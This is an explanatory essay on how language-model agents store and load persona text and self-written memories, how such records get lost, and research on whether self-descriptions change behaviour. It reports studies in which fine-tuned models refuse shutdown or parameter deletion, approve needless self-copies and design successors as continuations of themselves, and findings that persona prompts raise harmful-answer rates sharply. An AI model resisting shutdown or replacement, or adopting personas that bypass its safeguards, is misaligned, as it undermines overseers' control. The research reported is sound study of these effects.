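# Self-descriptions and persona memories in language-model agents: whether they shape behaviour and how their loss would be detected

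## What an agent stores about itself and how the model comes to read it

A language-model agent is a language model that software runs in a loop, with tools and stored records, so that it can act over many steps and sessions. Many agents keep written records about themselves, such as a personality description, a list of values, and notes on what they did last week and what their owner thought of it. Developers and users tend to treat these records as the agent's character. Researchers can study whether the records shape what the agent does, and how anyone would notice if one went missing, without taking a view on consciousness, because both questions are about observable behaviour.

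The records matter because a language model keeps nothing between calls. Each call takes in text and produces text, but leaves the model's weights, the numbers fixed by training, unchanged. If yesterday's conversation is to affect today's, something has to put text about it into today's context, which is all the text the model reads before it produces its next output. *Hindsight is 20/20* (Latimer, Boschi and colleagues, 2025), a paper on a memory architecture called Hindsight, describes the usual arrangement as a store of snippets attached to an "otherwise stateless model". The *Memory overview* for OpenClaw, an open-source program for running personal agents, likewise states that the model remembers only what is saved to disk and that "there is no hidden state".

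An agent's past and character can therefore reach the model through its weights or its context. The weights supply a default character, which is how the model behaves and what it calls itself when the context contains no record about the agent. Two agents on the same model share that default unless someone has trained a separate copy for one of them. Any other differences between them have to come from text in the context. An operator can also swap the model and keep the text. Letta, a company that sells a platform for long-lived agents, describes this situation with the slogan "The model is ephemeral. The agent is not." It is debatable whether it is still the same agent after the swap.

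The harness is the software that assembles the model's input, runs its tools and stores its records. It controls what the model reads, except for what the model looks up with a tool. The harness puts the most important text in the system prompt, the part of the context that the operator or harness sets. Developers train models to give the system prompt more authority than a user's messages.

The running example is Mira, an invented office agent that handles mail, appointments and payments for the owner of a small firm. (*OpenClaw AI Agents*, from Bau Lab at Northeastern University, lists an unrelated real agent of the same name.) Mira's persona text, the stored description of what the agent is and how it behaves, includes the sentence "I ask the owner before any step that I cannot reverse." Mira has also written a memory: "Paid the Harlow invoice without asking. The owner corrected me. Ask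 first, even when the amount is small."

### One session, step by step

Suppose the owner opens a new session and types "Please deal with the Harlow invoice." The sequence is then roughly as follows, though details differ between products.

1. The harness loads the persona text. Hermes, an agent program from the company Nous Research, keeps it in a file called SOUL.md. According to Nous Research's *Use SOUL.md with Hermes*, the harness reads the file, scans it for prompt injection (planted text meant to hijack the model), shortens it if it is too long, and places it first in the system prompt with no wrapper text around it.

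2. The harness searches the memory store for records that bear on the owner's message, or gives the model a search tool and leaves the model to call it. Here the wanted record is the correction over the earlier payment.

3. The harness joins everything into one text: system prompt, tool descriptions, loaded and retrieved records, the conversation so far, the new message. A record outside this text has no influence on the next output.

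4. The model produces an output, which may be a reply to the owner or a request to use a tool. If it is a request to make a payment, the harness executes it, appends the result to the context and calls the model again. Each round is a fresh call on a slightly longer text.

5. The agent may write a new record, for instance that the owner approved the payment, and the harness saves it.

A saved record may not take effect immediately. According to Nous Research's *Which File Does What?*, Hermes copies its memory files into the system prompt when a session starts and does not update that copy until the next session, because keeping the opening unchanged lets the system reuse earlier computation. If the owner corrects Mira mid-session and Mira writes the correction down, the file on disk changes immediately but the system prompt does not. For the rest of that session, the correction can affect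 the model only through the conversation or the tool's confirmation that it saved the note. The system prompt includes the correction from the next session on.

Even people who run these agents can be unclear about how the persona text reaches the model. The Bau Lab page says that SOUL.md is already in the prompt when the agent "starts thinking", but a few lines later it says that the agent reads SOUL.md on its first action because another file instructs it to. These mechanisms can fail in different ways. In the second, a model that skips the instruction never sees its persona text. OpenClaw's own documentation is clearer. The May 2026 version of *System prompt* lists SOUL.md among the files that the harness inserts on every turn, so the model doesn't need to open them.

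### Four kinds of record

Agents also store a lot of information that is not about themselves, and products often keep it in files next to the agent's self-descriptions, with similar names. So it helps to distinguish four kinds of record.

Persona text describes the agent: its name, manner, values and habits of conduct. Self-written memories are the agent's own records of events, lessons and its behaviour. Together they make up the agent's persona memory, which is the subject here. Agents also store operating rules, such as which folder holds the contracts or which test command to run, and facts about the user, such as the owner's name, preferences and projects. Losing either can do real damage, but to the agent's competence or its knowledge of the user rather than to its record of itself.

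Current products make these distinctions in broadly similar ways. OpenClaw's *Agent workspace* assigns persona, tone and boundaries to SOUL.md and operating instructions to AGENTS.md. Letta uses "memory blocks", labelled sections of text that the harness places at the front of the prompt. Letta's *Memory blocks (core memory)* gives an example persona block that reads "I am a helpful assistant named Sam. I enjoy helping users solve problems", preceded by a short description telling the model that the block guides how it behaves and responds. The agent can edit the block unless the developer has made it read-only. According to Letta's *Memory Blocks*, the pairing of a persona block with a "human" block for facts about the user comes from MemGPT, an earlier research system in which the agent managed its own context.

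Hindsight gives each agent three disposition scores from 1 to 5, for skepticism, literalism and empathy, and a fourth value between 0 and 1 for how strongly the dispositions should influence the agent's opinions. A language model cannot do much with bare scores, so the harness converts them into ordinary persona text in the system message, with a sentence like "You are generally trusting, interpret language flexibly, and are highly empathetic". The system message also includes the agent's name and a short first-person background. Latimer and colleagues illustrate the intended effect with two configurations of one agent that read the same facts about remote work. The trusting, flexible, empathetic one might conclude that remote work enables creativity, while the skeptical, literal, detached one might conclude that it lacks structure and accountability.

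| System | Persona text | Self-written memories | Operating rules | Facts about the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | SOUL.md, IDENTITY.md | MEMORY.md, daily notes | AGENTS.md | USER.md |
| Hermes (Nous Research) | SOUL.md | MEMORY.md | AGENTS.md or .hermes.md | USER.md |
| Letta | persona block | persona block, searchable archive | read-only blocks, for example company policies | human block |
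| Hindsight (Latimer and colleagues) | name, background, disposition scores | first-person experiences, opinions | – | facts about the world, summaries of people |

The files don't divide as neatly as the columns suggest. MEMORY.md in Hermes holds tool quirks and project conventions as well as lessons the agent has learned, and only some of those lessons concern its own conduct. Mira's sentence about asking first would also fit among the operating rules. OpenClaw's *SOUL.md personality guide* recommends SOUL.md for "voice, stance, and style" and AGENTS.md for rules, but it also counts boundaries as part of a persona, and it supplies a prompt that the owner can use to have the agent rewrite SOUL.md. Mira's sentence counts as persona text because it describes what kind of agent Mira is and because the harness loads it with the rest of that description. The same words in AGENTS.md might well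 have the same effect on a payment. An experimenter who removes SOUL.md therefore needs to know what the owner has put in it, since a change in behaviour could come from losing a character sketch or from losing a rule in the same file.

### Loaded every time, or fetched by search

Whether the harness always loads a record or the agent has to search for it matters a great deal for detecting its loss. Persona text is usually of the first kind, while memories the agent writes itself can be either. OpenClaw loads MEMORY.md, a short curated file, at the start of a private session, but leaves the detailed daily notes on disk for the agent to search. It loads the last two days' notes only when the user explicitly starts afresh. Letta likewise keeps older messages and a long-term archive outside the context, and the agent retrieves them with search tools.

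The split saves space in the context. Every loaded word takes up part of the context on every call, so harnesses limit how much they load. The May 2026 version of OpenClaw had default limits of 12,000 characters per file and 60,000 in total. An agent that has worked for a year will have written far more than that about what it has done, and it can reach most of that text only by searching.

The best-known way of ranking such memories dates from 2023. *Generative Agents* (2023) describes 25 simulated villagers, each driven by a language model and each with a "memory stream", a running list of short observations in plain language. When a villager had to act, the harness scored every record in the stream:

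$$\text{score} = \alpha_{\text{recency}}\cdot\text{recency} + \alpha_{\text{importance}}\cdot\text{importance} + \alpha_{\text{relevance}}\cdot\text{relevance}$$

Recency is $0.995^h$, where $h$ is the number of hours of game time since the harness last retrieved the record. Importance is a rating that the language model gives when it first stores the record, from 1 (such as brushing one's teeth) to 10 (such as a break-up). Relevance measures how close the record is in meaning to the current situation. A model turns each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and relevance is the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings. The harness rescales each component to run from 0 to 1, sets all three weights $\alpha$ to 1, and adds the highest-ranked records until the available context is full.

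A decay factor of 0.995 an hour halves a record's recency score in a little under six days and reduces it to about 0.03 after thirty. Suppose Mira's harness last retrieved the Harlow correction a month ago, and suppose (the numbers are invented) that it scores 0.9 for importance and 0.9 for relevance, totalling 1.83. A note from this morning, "Harlow invoice arrived, filed it", might score 1.0 for recency, 0.1 for importance and 0.95 for relevance, totalling 2.05, and so rank above the correction. If the morning's mail has produced enough similar notes to fill the space, Mira's model will decide about the payment without reading the correction. Doubling the weight on importance reverses the order, 2.73 to 2.15, so whether the model reads a lesson can depend on an arbitrary-looking constant in the harness. Retrieval also resets a record's recency, so memories in regular use stay near the top,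 while a lesson about a rare situation keeps losing recency until the situation arises and the agent needs it.

*Beyond Memory Leaderboards* (2026) claims that most retrieval-based memories still use this scheme. That may be true across the field, but the newer designs here differ from it. With an embedding provider, OpenClaw's search combines similarity in meaning with exact keyword matching. Hindsight runs up to four searches in parallel: by meaning, by keyword, by links between records that share a person or a cause, and by date when the query mentions a time. It merges the ranked lists by giving each record $1/(60+r)$ points for rank $r$ in a list, and a second model re-ranks the result. Hindsight then adds records in order until they reach a fixed budget of tokens, the word fragments used to measure text length. Even with good ranking, records that don't fit the budget are left out.

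*Generative Agents* also mixed persona text with memory, which later products mostly avoid. The designers wrote one paragraph about each villager, and the harness split it at the semicolons and stored the pieces in the memory stream as ordinary records, where they competed with everything the villager later observed. The villagers then added to their own descriptions. Whenever the importance ratings of recent events added up to more than 150, which happened two or three times a day, the harness had the model pose questions about the villager's latest 100 records and write down its conclusions, with pointers to the evidence. This added a self-description that no designer had written to one villager's stream, which said that he "is dedicated to his research on gentrification".

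### Five forms of loss

A persona memory is lost to the model whenever the record fails to reach its context, and most of the ways this can happen leave a file in place.

In Letta, several agents can share one memory block. Deleting the block removes it from all of them, including any that whoever deletes it has forgotten about.

Overwriting is easier to miss because the block still contains text. Setting a Letta block's value replaces its entire content, and if two processes write to the block at the same time, the later write erases the earlier one. A script that updates Mira's job title this way could remove the sentence about asking first and leave a persona block that still looks intact.

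A record can also be lost when it is summarised. When a conversation outgrows the context, the harness replaces the older part with a shorter version, a process called compaction. OpenClaw first runs a hidden turn that reminds the agent to save anything important, but compaction goes ahead even if that turn fails, and sessions without write access to the workspace skip OpenClaw's standard file-saving step. A scheduled background process also merges daily notes into MEMORY.md. Either process could reduce Mira's correction to "handles supplier invoices; owner likes to stay informed", which is accurate but useless. OpenClaw advises that a note meant to govern later action should state when it applies, when it expires, what to avoid and on whose authority, but a summary that keeps only the gist is likely to omit those details.

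Failed retrieval affects records that depend on search. The ranking may put the record too low, as in the Harlow calculation, or the search may not finish. OpenClaw allows one second for automatic retrieval of project memories; if time runs out, the turn continues without them and the harness writes a line in its log. A slow store can cause this several turns in a row. The agent can still search on purpose, but it needs a reason to suspect there is something to find.

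The last form is a record that is stored but not delivered to the model, and it has the most varied causes. The harness may cut a long file short, so the model never receives a sentence near the end. OpenClaw loads MEMORY.md only in the main private session, so Mira in a group chat would lack a correction filed there. It also leaves the file out of the automatic context if its records mark the file as coming from an untrusted source. In the May 2026 version, sub-agents (helpers that the main agent starts for part of a task) received AGENTS.md and a file of tool notes but not SOUL.md. If Mira had handed the Harlow invoice to a sub-agent, the model making the payment would not have read that Mira asks first. Hermes substitutes a built-in default identity when SOUL.md is missing, empty or unloadable, so the agent keeps responding fluently under a different identity. A resumed session may also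 fail to reload the persona text. In most of these cases the stored file is intact, so an owner who opened it would not see the problem.

A record that reaches the model but has no effect is a different fault from one that never reaches it. Letta, which has a commercial interest in the matter, reports that some models receive relevant memories about an agent's past decisions but still answer from general knowledge.

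## What a self-description does once it is in the model's context

Suppose the harness includes the sentence "I ask the owner before any step that I cannot reverse" at the start of the context in every call. The model uses the whole context to assign a probability to every possible next token. The software draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the context and repeats the process until the output is complete. A finished output $y$, such as a reply or a request to make a payment, is therefore a draw from a distribution $p(y \mid x)$, where $x$ is the context before the output begins.

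Mira's sentence can affect her conduct only by shifting this distribution. Write $s$ for the sentence and $x$ for everything else the model reads. The effect of the sentence on asking is then

$$p(\text{ask} \mid s, x) - p(\text{ask} \mid x)$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model asks before paying in 80 cases out of 100 without the sentence, because it is cautious about money by default, and in 95 with it. The sentence raises the rate by 15 percentage points, but in most sessions nobody could tell from Mira's conduct whether the model had read it. A sentence that only describes what the model already does has almost no effect, however reliably the harness loads it.

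### Instruction, evidence or premise

A sentence about the agent could shift this distribution in at least three ways. The model may treat it as an instruction, since developers have trained it to follow instructions. It may treat it as evidence about which character is speaking. The model learned to predict text by many kinds of writer, so a line in which the speaker asks before acting makes a cautious next line more probable. Or the model may use the sentence as a premise, combining it with other facts to work out what to do.

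The form of Mira's sentence matters, so the table below shows it as an order, a trait and a past event.

| Form | As an instruction | As evidence about the speaker | As a premise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order: "Ask the owner before any step that you cannot reverse." | Direct | Weak: the owner wants caution, but Mira may not be cautious | The owner wants a say, and a transfer is final, so ask |
| Trait: "I ask the owner before any step that I cannot reverse." | Indirect: works if the model takes a description as a part to play | Strong: the speaker is someone who asks | I ask before final steps, and a transfer is final, so ask |
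| Past event: "Paid the Harlow invoice without asking. The owner corrected me." | None | Mixed: on the one occasion in the record, this agent paid first | The owner objected last time and probably would again, so ask |

The past event is partly evidence of the wrong character, because it shows an agent paying without asking. A model that simply continued the pattern would pay again, so the event helps only if the model draws the lesson from the correction. Mira's stored memory avoids this problem by ending with an instruction, "Ask first, even when the amount is small". This is a good reason for an agent to record lessons as well as events.

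To distinguish the three, an experimenter could first tell Mira that the bank lets customers recall a transfer for 24 hours. If the model is using the trait sentence as a premise, it should ask less often, because the payment no longer counts as irreversible. If the sentence works mainly as evidence of a cautious character, the recall period should have less effect, and Mira should also become more careful in ways the sentence never mentions, such as double-checking dates. If the model is following an instruction, its behaviour should depend on who wrote the sentence and where it appears.

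Most experiments on persona text don't separate these. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (Wilson, Dang and colleagues, 2026) reports a week-long experiment with OpenClaw agents on Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents. Four of the agents had different SOUL.md files, while the model and the other files were held fixed. An agent with the default file averaged 92 words per contribution. "Oracle", which was instructed to speak rarely and with certainty, averaged 9, and "Explainer" averaged 261. "Contrarian" used phrases of disagreement 33 times per hundred sentences, three times the default agent's rate. These are large differences, though each persona had only one agent. But the files mixed values and tone with explicit boundaries and posting habits, and each session began with an instruction to "engage per your SOUL.md personality". The experiment shows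 that persona text can change conduct a great deal when the agent is explicitly told to follow it. Mira's owner gives no such instruction when typing "Please deal with the Harlow invoice".

Opinion questions provide a cleaner case. *What's the Difference?* (2025) compared a model's answers with and without a description such as "You are a conservative person, often valuing tradition, cautious about change". The description changed which statements the model agreed with and the arguments it gave, with the "conservative" persona appealing to traditional roles and responsibility. For one combination of prompt and persona, 20% of the answers departed from the expected yes-or-no style. The description contains no order about how to answer, but "You are" at the top of a prompt is a familiar way of asking a model to play a part, so here too the model may have treated the description as an instruction.

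### System prompt, user turn or retrieved note

If the model treats Mira's sentence as an instruction, the system prompt may not be the best place for it, even though the system prompt has greater authority. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) compared putting the same block of rules for an essay in the system prompt with putting it at the start of the user's message, and counted how many rules the essay obeyed. With 160 rules, moving the block to the user's message raised compliance by 6.6 points for Claude Haiku and 5.1 for one Qwen model. It lowered compliance by 8.7 points for Gemini Flash and 1.8 for another Qwen model, and made no clear difference for Claude Sonnet 5. For four of the five models, placement mattered more than the format of the rules.

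Compliance may also be the wrong thing to maximise. *SCOPE* (2025) tested guidelines for an agent on GAIA, a benchmark of multi-step assistant tasks. The agent solved 46.1% of the tasks with the guidelines in the system prompt and 41.2% with them in the user prompt, while the baseline solved 32.7%. Yet the agent made fewer errors with the guidelines in the user prompt (1,000 against 1,461) and reached the step limit less often. The researchers hypothesise that the agent followed guidelines in the user prompt too strictly and stopped early, but treated those in the system prompt as background to its own exploration. Splitting the guidelines between the two prompts gave the worst result of the four ways of arranging them, at 35.8%.

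Both experiments concern rules, so they apply to Mira's sentence when it is written as an order, and only loosely when it describes a trait. But they do show that a harness can affect behaviour by moving a sentence from one slot to another. An update that moves persona text from the system prompt into the first user message may change how often Mira asks, even though every word is still in the context.

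The model also has to identify what kind of text a retrieved note is. A line such as "Ask first, even when the amount is small" might be the agent's own lesson, a remark by the owner, or planted text of the sort that Hermes scans for. *SemaClaw* (2026) describes a harness that inserts the persona, the index of memories and the current workspace under separate headings at each call, so that the model can distinguish text about the agent from text about the task. Headings should matter most for instructions, because their authority depends on who gave them. They should matter less for records of past events, which the model can use as facts whoever wrote them, provided it treats the note as accurate.

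Retrieved notes also affect each other. Wang, Thomas and colleagues (2026), in *Memory makes the difference*, sorted the memories that conversational systems retrieve by their role in the reply. Memories that clarified the user's request made responses more accurate and better at following constraints, while irrelevant memories made them stray from the topic and follow constraints less closely. A harness that retrieves twenty records to raise the chance of including the correction about Harlow may therefore weaken the correction's effect by adding nineteen other records.

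### Why a search can miss the trait

A harness that fetches records by search has to pick them before the model reads them. Given the request "Please deal with the Harlow invoice", the search may miss the record "I ask the owner before any step that I cannot reverse", because the two are not close in meaning. They are related because a bank transfer is hard to undo, but neither text contains that fact. The model could easily make the connection if it saw both.

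*Keep It InMind* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested whether six memory systems apply a fact about a user when the right answer to a later request depends on it. In one of its 125 tasks, the user has a tree-nut allergy and later asks for a macaron recipe, which normally calls for almond flour. Each fact appeared in the middle of a long history of conversations. The systems recalled the fact in 76% to 100% of cases when asked for it directly, but applied it in at most 14.4% of cases when the request was indirect. The same model got 84.0% right when the fact was already in its context.

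The search was at fault. For the indirect requests, no system delivered the fact to the model more than 12% of the time, and an embedding with eight times as many dimensions helped only a little. A deliberately simple alternative, which always kept a running profile in the model's context, reached 68.8%. These rates are for hard cases, since Li and colleagues discarded 700 of their 1,000 candidate tasks for having a fact and a request that were too alike. The facts were also about users, not agents. But a trait sentence has the same features they selected for. It is general, it doesn't mention an invoice, and its relevance to a particular job has to be inferred.

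Other work suggests that memory search misses values and goals more often than ordinary facts. *Madeleine* (Shi, 2026) reports that two embedding models left 33% to 43% of the relevant goals and values out of their ten best matches, compared with about 11% to 13% of causes. Shi then trained the search on simulated lives, in which an early statement becomes relevant to a later remark on another topic. This training raised the share of correct answers from 38.0% to 46.7% for values and from 29.0% to 45.7% for goals, so more than half the answers were still wrong. *TriggerBench* (2026) tests whether models act on earlier constraints at the right moment. In several of its categories, the constraint was about as close in meaning to the later request as unrelated background conversation was. The benchmark does this by design, but a careful person's principles are often just as distant in meaning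 from the jobs they apply to.

A search prompted by the Harlow invoice may well find Mira's correction, which contains the words "Harlow invoice", if newer notes don't crowd it out. A search prompted by "Clear out the old client folders" probably finds neither the correction nor the trait sentence, although deleting the folders may be harder to undo than any payment. This is a practical reason to load trait sentences in every session and leave only events to the search. If the owner asks Mira "Do you check with me before irreversible steps?", a correct answer doesn't show that the trait sentence will be in context when Mira is about to take such a step, because the wording of the question helps the search find the sentence.

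### Inferring a character from past answers

The idea that a model reads its context as evidence about the speaker has a mathematical form. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, treat the model as if it held a degree of belief in each possible character $c$ and updated it by Bayes' rule:

$$p(y \mid x) \propto \int_c p(y \mid c)\, p(x \mid c)\, p(c)$$

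Here $p(c)$ is how probable the character is before any context, $p(x \mid c)$ is how well the context fits the character, and $p(y \mid c)$ is how the character would respond. "Belief" is shorthand for a quantity that predicts outputs.

To test this, they used question sets that describe a personality, such as narcissism or moral nihilism. Each question gives a statement and asks the model whether it is something it would say. The researchers filled the context with up to 128 such questions, each with the answer that the chosen personality would give, and then measured the probability that the model would answer the next one in the same way. Nothing in the context told the model to be narcissistic. The probability still rose, slowly at first, then steeply, then levelling off near its maximum. For $N$ answered questions, the log odds in favour of the personality follow

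$$\log o = b + \gamma N^{1-\alpha} + a m$$

where $b$ is the starting level, $\gamma$ and $\alpha$ describe how fast evidence builds up, and $m$ is the strength of an optional push applied inside the model (zero for now).

With the invented values $b = -4$, $\gamma = 1$ and $\alpha = 0.5$, the probability of answering in character is 2% with no examples, 5% with one, 27% with nine, 50% with sixteen and 73% with twenty-five. If the character were less foreign to the model, with $b = -2$, four examples would be enough to reach 50%. So a single record of past conduct has little effect against a strong contrary default, but can be decisive when the probability is already near 50%. Predictions from the fitted formula correlated at 0.98 with the behaviour of Llama-3.1-8B on data left out of the fitting.

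The models were small, the questions were yes-or-no, and the formula describes averages over many contexts. The formula also counts examples of conduct, and gives no way to convert a sentence like "I ask the owner" into a number of examples. As a claim about a general habit, the sentence could count as many examples, or as less than one if the model gives little weight to what a character claims about itself. The worry about Mira's log still applies. A month of notes in which she paid small invoices without asking is evidence that she is an agent who does that, and it sits in the same context as the sentence that describes her otherwise.

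Radmard (2025), in *I Am Large, I Contain Multitudes*, tested whether yes-or-no answers to nonsense questions could carry a persona's influence into a new context. He prompted models with either a well-behaved persona or one that gave bad advice in a single area. After the models had given some advice, he asked them nonsense questions, such as whether teaspoons whistle symphonies, and recorded how strongly each model leaned towards "yes" or "no". He then placed the questions and the persona's preferred answers in a fresh context with no persona prompt. In Mistral Small 24B, the badly behaved persona's answers usually made unsafe advice more probable than random answers did. Because the questions were the same in both cases, only the pattern of yes and no could carry the information.

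This is weak evidence on its own. Radmard picked the questions that best separated the personas, and he measured shifts in the probability of prewritten answers rather than the answers the models wrote themselves. The effect was inconsistent in Llama 3.1 8B. In Mistral, it reversed when he removed the persona prompt but left the bad advice in place while collecting the answers, and he could only guess why. His post is a short summary that LessWrong's moderators rejected. The result does fit earlier work. *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (2023) trained a simple classifier on a model's internal activity while it processed a question, and the classifier predicted better than chance whether the coming answer would be true. Its accuracy was no better than chance on the opening instruction, which was the same for every question, and highest after the model had processed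 the whole question. The paper interprets this as a sign that the model settles on a more truthful or less truthful speaker before it starts to answer.

### What persona text changes inside the model

While a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. Researchers can average the activations over responses that show some trait, subtract the average over responses that don't, and obtain a direction that stands for the trait. Chen and colleagues used this method in *Persona Vectors* (2025). As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, their procedure needs only a description of the trait in plain language and then runs automatically. With $\bar h_{+}$ and $\bar h_{-}$ for the two averages,

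$$v = \bar h_{+} - \bar h_{-}, \qquad h \leftarrow h + \alpha v$$

Adding a positive multiple of $v$ to the activations makes the model show the trait more, and adding a negative multiple suppresses it. Researchers can also monitor the trait by measuring how far activations lie along $v$, without relying on what the model writes about itself. Chen and colleagues extracted directions for traits such as sycophancy and the tendency to hallucinate, and used them to detect changes in character after further training.

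Bigelow and colleagues used the same kind of direction for the push $m$ in their formula, and found that the effects of the push and the examples in context add together. With the invented values above, a push worth 2 lowers the tipping point from sixteen examples to four. So text about a character and direct changes to the activations appear to act on the same quantity, at least in these small models.

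In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) studied how models represent whole characters. They wrote system prompts for 275 roles, from lawyer and debugger to ghost and hive, put 240 questions to three open models in each role, and averaged the activations over the answers that stayed in role. In all three models, the roles varied most along a line from fantastical characters to evaluators, reviewers and consultants. The models' default character lay almost at the consultants' end. The researchers defined the Assistant Axis as the average activation of the default character minus the average over the roles.

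Persona text in a system prompt therefore measurably affects a model's internal activity. The axis also helps cause behaviour. When the models were told only that they were, say, a debugger, they usually took on the work but kept their own name. When asked its name, Qwen answered "My name is Qwen." After the researchers pushed its activations away from the Assistant end of the axis, it called itself Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience. A role can thus change what a model does while its default identity stays in place, so the name a model gives is a poor sign of how much of a persona text is affecting its behaviour.

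Persona prompts can also change much more than tone. The three models gave harmful answers to between 0.5% and 4.5% of a set of harmful questions when they got the question alone. With prompts that cast them as a character likely to comply, the rate was between 65.3% and 88.5%. Lu and colleagues then set a floor $\tau$ under the model's position on the axis,

$$h \leftarrow h - v \cdot \min(\langle h, v\rangle - \tau,\ 0)$$

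which leaves the activations alone when the model is within its usual range and pulls them back when it falls below. This removed nearly 60% of the harmful answers without lowering scores on tests of ability.

In simulated conversations of up to 15 turns, the content of the user's latest message predicted between 53% and 77% of the variance in the model's position on the axis in its next response, but only about 10% of the variance in the change from the previous response. Requests for practical tasks kept the model near its default character, while emotional disclosures and demands that it reflect on its own nature moved it away. These models had no persona text, so the result concerns drift from the default, but it suggests that a user's latest message can counteract the effect of persona text at the start of a long context.

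The axis would be a poor way to detect the loss of Mira's persona text. A careful office assistant is already close to the default character, so the reading might hardly change. A direction extracted for "asks before acting" would be a better candidate, though the agent's owner would need access to the model's internals, which commercial providers rarely offer. Lu and colleagues also note that none of their models was a frontier model or had been trained for reasoning.

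### Whether description alone changes choices

Instructions clearly change what a model does. It is less obvious that a self-description would change a model's behaviour if it contained no instructions and no examples of the behaviour it describes. *On the functional self of LLMs* calls it plausible, though surprising, that a model's picture of itself has no causal effect on its behaviour.

According to the argument that a self-description affects behaviour, training gives a model general tendencies concerning itself, such as a reluctance to approve its own destruction. These tendencies don't specify what counts as the self. If a description does, the model applies the tendencies to whatever the description identifies as the self, and its choice changes even though the description contains no preference.

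Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*, tested this by fine-tuning, which is further training that changes a model's weights. An earlier study, *The Consciousness Cluster* (2026) by Chua, Betley, Marks and Evans, had trained models to claim that they were conscious. According to Hao and Ho, those models then showed related preferences about shutdown, deletion of their weights, memory, monitoring and autonomy, though they hadn't been trained to have them. But claims to be conscious are associated with a great deal of human writing, including fiction about machines that don't want to die. Hao and Ho instead varied what the word "I" refers to, which has fewer such associations.

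They wrote five definitions of a model's identity, each covering what the model is, what counts as the same individual and when that individual ends. Under the Weights definition, for example, the model is one specific set of parameters and ends when no copy of that set exists. For each definition they produced 1,200 short dialogues, each with a question about identity and an answer, and had another model check that no answer stated or implied a preference, an intention, a value judgment or a claim to experience. They then trained five open-weight models on each set separately, which gave 25 variants.

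In the main test, a maintainer proposes to end one attribute of the deployment, for example by replacing the parameters and deleting every copy of the old ones. The maintainer says that both versions meet the team's requirements and leaves the decision to the model. In a second test, the model chooses three attributes to carry over to a new deployment and ranks them. The table shows the change from the untrained model in percentage points, averaged over the five models, for the attribute that each variant had learned to call "I".

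| Self-conception | "I" refers to | Refuses to end it | Ranks it first | Keeps it in the top three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | one set of parameters | +45 | +74 | +54 |
| Instance | one running process and its context | +52 | +45 | +32 |
| Family | the whole line of related models | +27 | +55 | +71 |
| Goal | the objective it works towards | +8 | +46 | +11 |
| Preference | its stable dispositions | +24 | +4 | +26 |

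Of the 75 comparisons behind these averages (five conceptions, three measures, five models), 72 went in the predicted direction. Refusals fell in 14 of 20 cases for attributes outside the variant's self-conception, so the models didn't become more defensive in general. The Family variant more often refused to end its line of models, but became 17 to 35 points less likely to refuse any other change.

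A further test suggests that the models use the description as a premise, rather than objecting to any proposal to delete parameters because training made the word "parameters" prominent. Hao and Ho proposed to shut down the deployment and delete its parameters while an identical deployment took over elsewhere. The Weights variants approved in 74% of cases, but in only 18% when the replacement was an unrelated model. Both proposals mention deleting parameters, but only in the first do the same parameters survive elsewhere, which is the condition for survival in the Weights definition. The Instance variants, whose definition allows no second copy, approved in only 11% and 5% of cases, against 47% and 58% for the untrained models.

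The tendency extended beyond protection to behaviours that were not in the dialogues. Untrained models approved a pointless copy of their own deployment 15% of the time, while models trained on the four conceptions that allow copies did so 42% to 53% of the time. When Hao and Ho asked how the model would configure a successor, untrained models made it follow the operator in 96% of cases, while the Family, Goal and Preference variants made it a continuation of themselves in 43% to 48%.

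Some of the numbers are less certain than they look. One of the untrained models, gpt-oss-120b, declined to answer most questions about its own deployment. It reached a decision on replacing its parameters in only 9 of 64 attempts, and the reported rate excludes the other 55. For that model, training also changed its willingness to answer. Hao and Ho trained each variant once, with a single random seed. Because the five models agree, the effects are unlikely to be accidental, but their exact sizes could well change on a second run.

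### From trained descriptions to persona text

The experiment supports the claim that a description without instructions can change choices, but it doesn't establish this for a persona file. Hao and Ho trained their descriptions into the weights over 150 steps, in which each model processed 1,200 dialogues twice. Mira's model reads her sentence as text in the context, with its default character fully intact. In Bigelow and colleagues' formula, training is plausibly more like a change in the starting level $b$ than an extra piece of evidence. A change in $b$ is present in every conversation, whether or not the harness loads anything.

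The outcomes were also choices between labelled options in a described situation. No model had tools, and Hao and Ho state that they didn't test whether the preferences carry over into action. Their definitions describe what the agent is, whereas Mira's sentence describes a habit, which may be easier to act on because it names the conduct, but that is a guess.

The closest test of a self-description in context is *The Artificial Self* (2026) by Douglas, Kulveit and colleagues. According to Hao and Ho, Douglas and colleagues used system prompts to tell models where the boundary of their self lay (the running instance, the weights, the persona, the whole software system and so on), then measured the effect on a misalignment task and on the identities the models said they preferred. They argue that moving this boundary can change behaviour as much as changing the model's goals. The method is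 close to what a harness does with persona text. But because the description is in the system prompt, a model that acts as described may be doing what it thinks the operator wants rather than drawing a conclusion from the description. An owner who only cares whether the text works can ignore this difference, but it matters when the same words arrive as a retrieved note, without the system prompt's authority.

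Tests of whether persona text shapes agents' behaviour have had mixed results. *Behavioral Assurance for Socially Deployed AI Agents* (2026) compared characters that were identical except for their persona specifications. Their tone, framing and humour differed sharply, but the core of their advice was largely the same. Facts stayed correct across characters, although the persona affected how complete the answers were. *Is this machine playing?* (2026) placed agents in a simulated island world, then reran five of them without SOUL.md and with a much shorter system prompt. After 30 hours, there was no clear difference in the range of activities the agents took up. However, the test covered only five agents, its coarse measure would miss changes in how they did things, and they still had memory files to write in. The memory transplants in *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form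 Interaction Among LLM Agents* (2026) indicate that memories can also change an agent's measured behaviour.

Mira's sentence is about a decision, so the stability of the advice is a worry for her owner that the variety of tone doesn't offset. A persona file could give her a recognisable voice but leave what she does before a payment largely to the model's default. How much the file affects her decisions may depend on the model. *M-CARE* (2026), a collection of case reports on unusual model behaviour, describes a Mistral model that survived in 95% of runs under one assigned persona and 15% under another, and a Claude Haiku model whose results hardly changed with the persona. If that contrast is general, an owner who moves Mira to a different model could lose most of the files' effect even after copying every file.

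## Reciting a self-description, expressing it and acting on it

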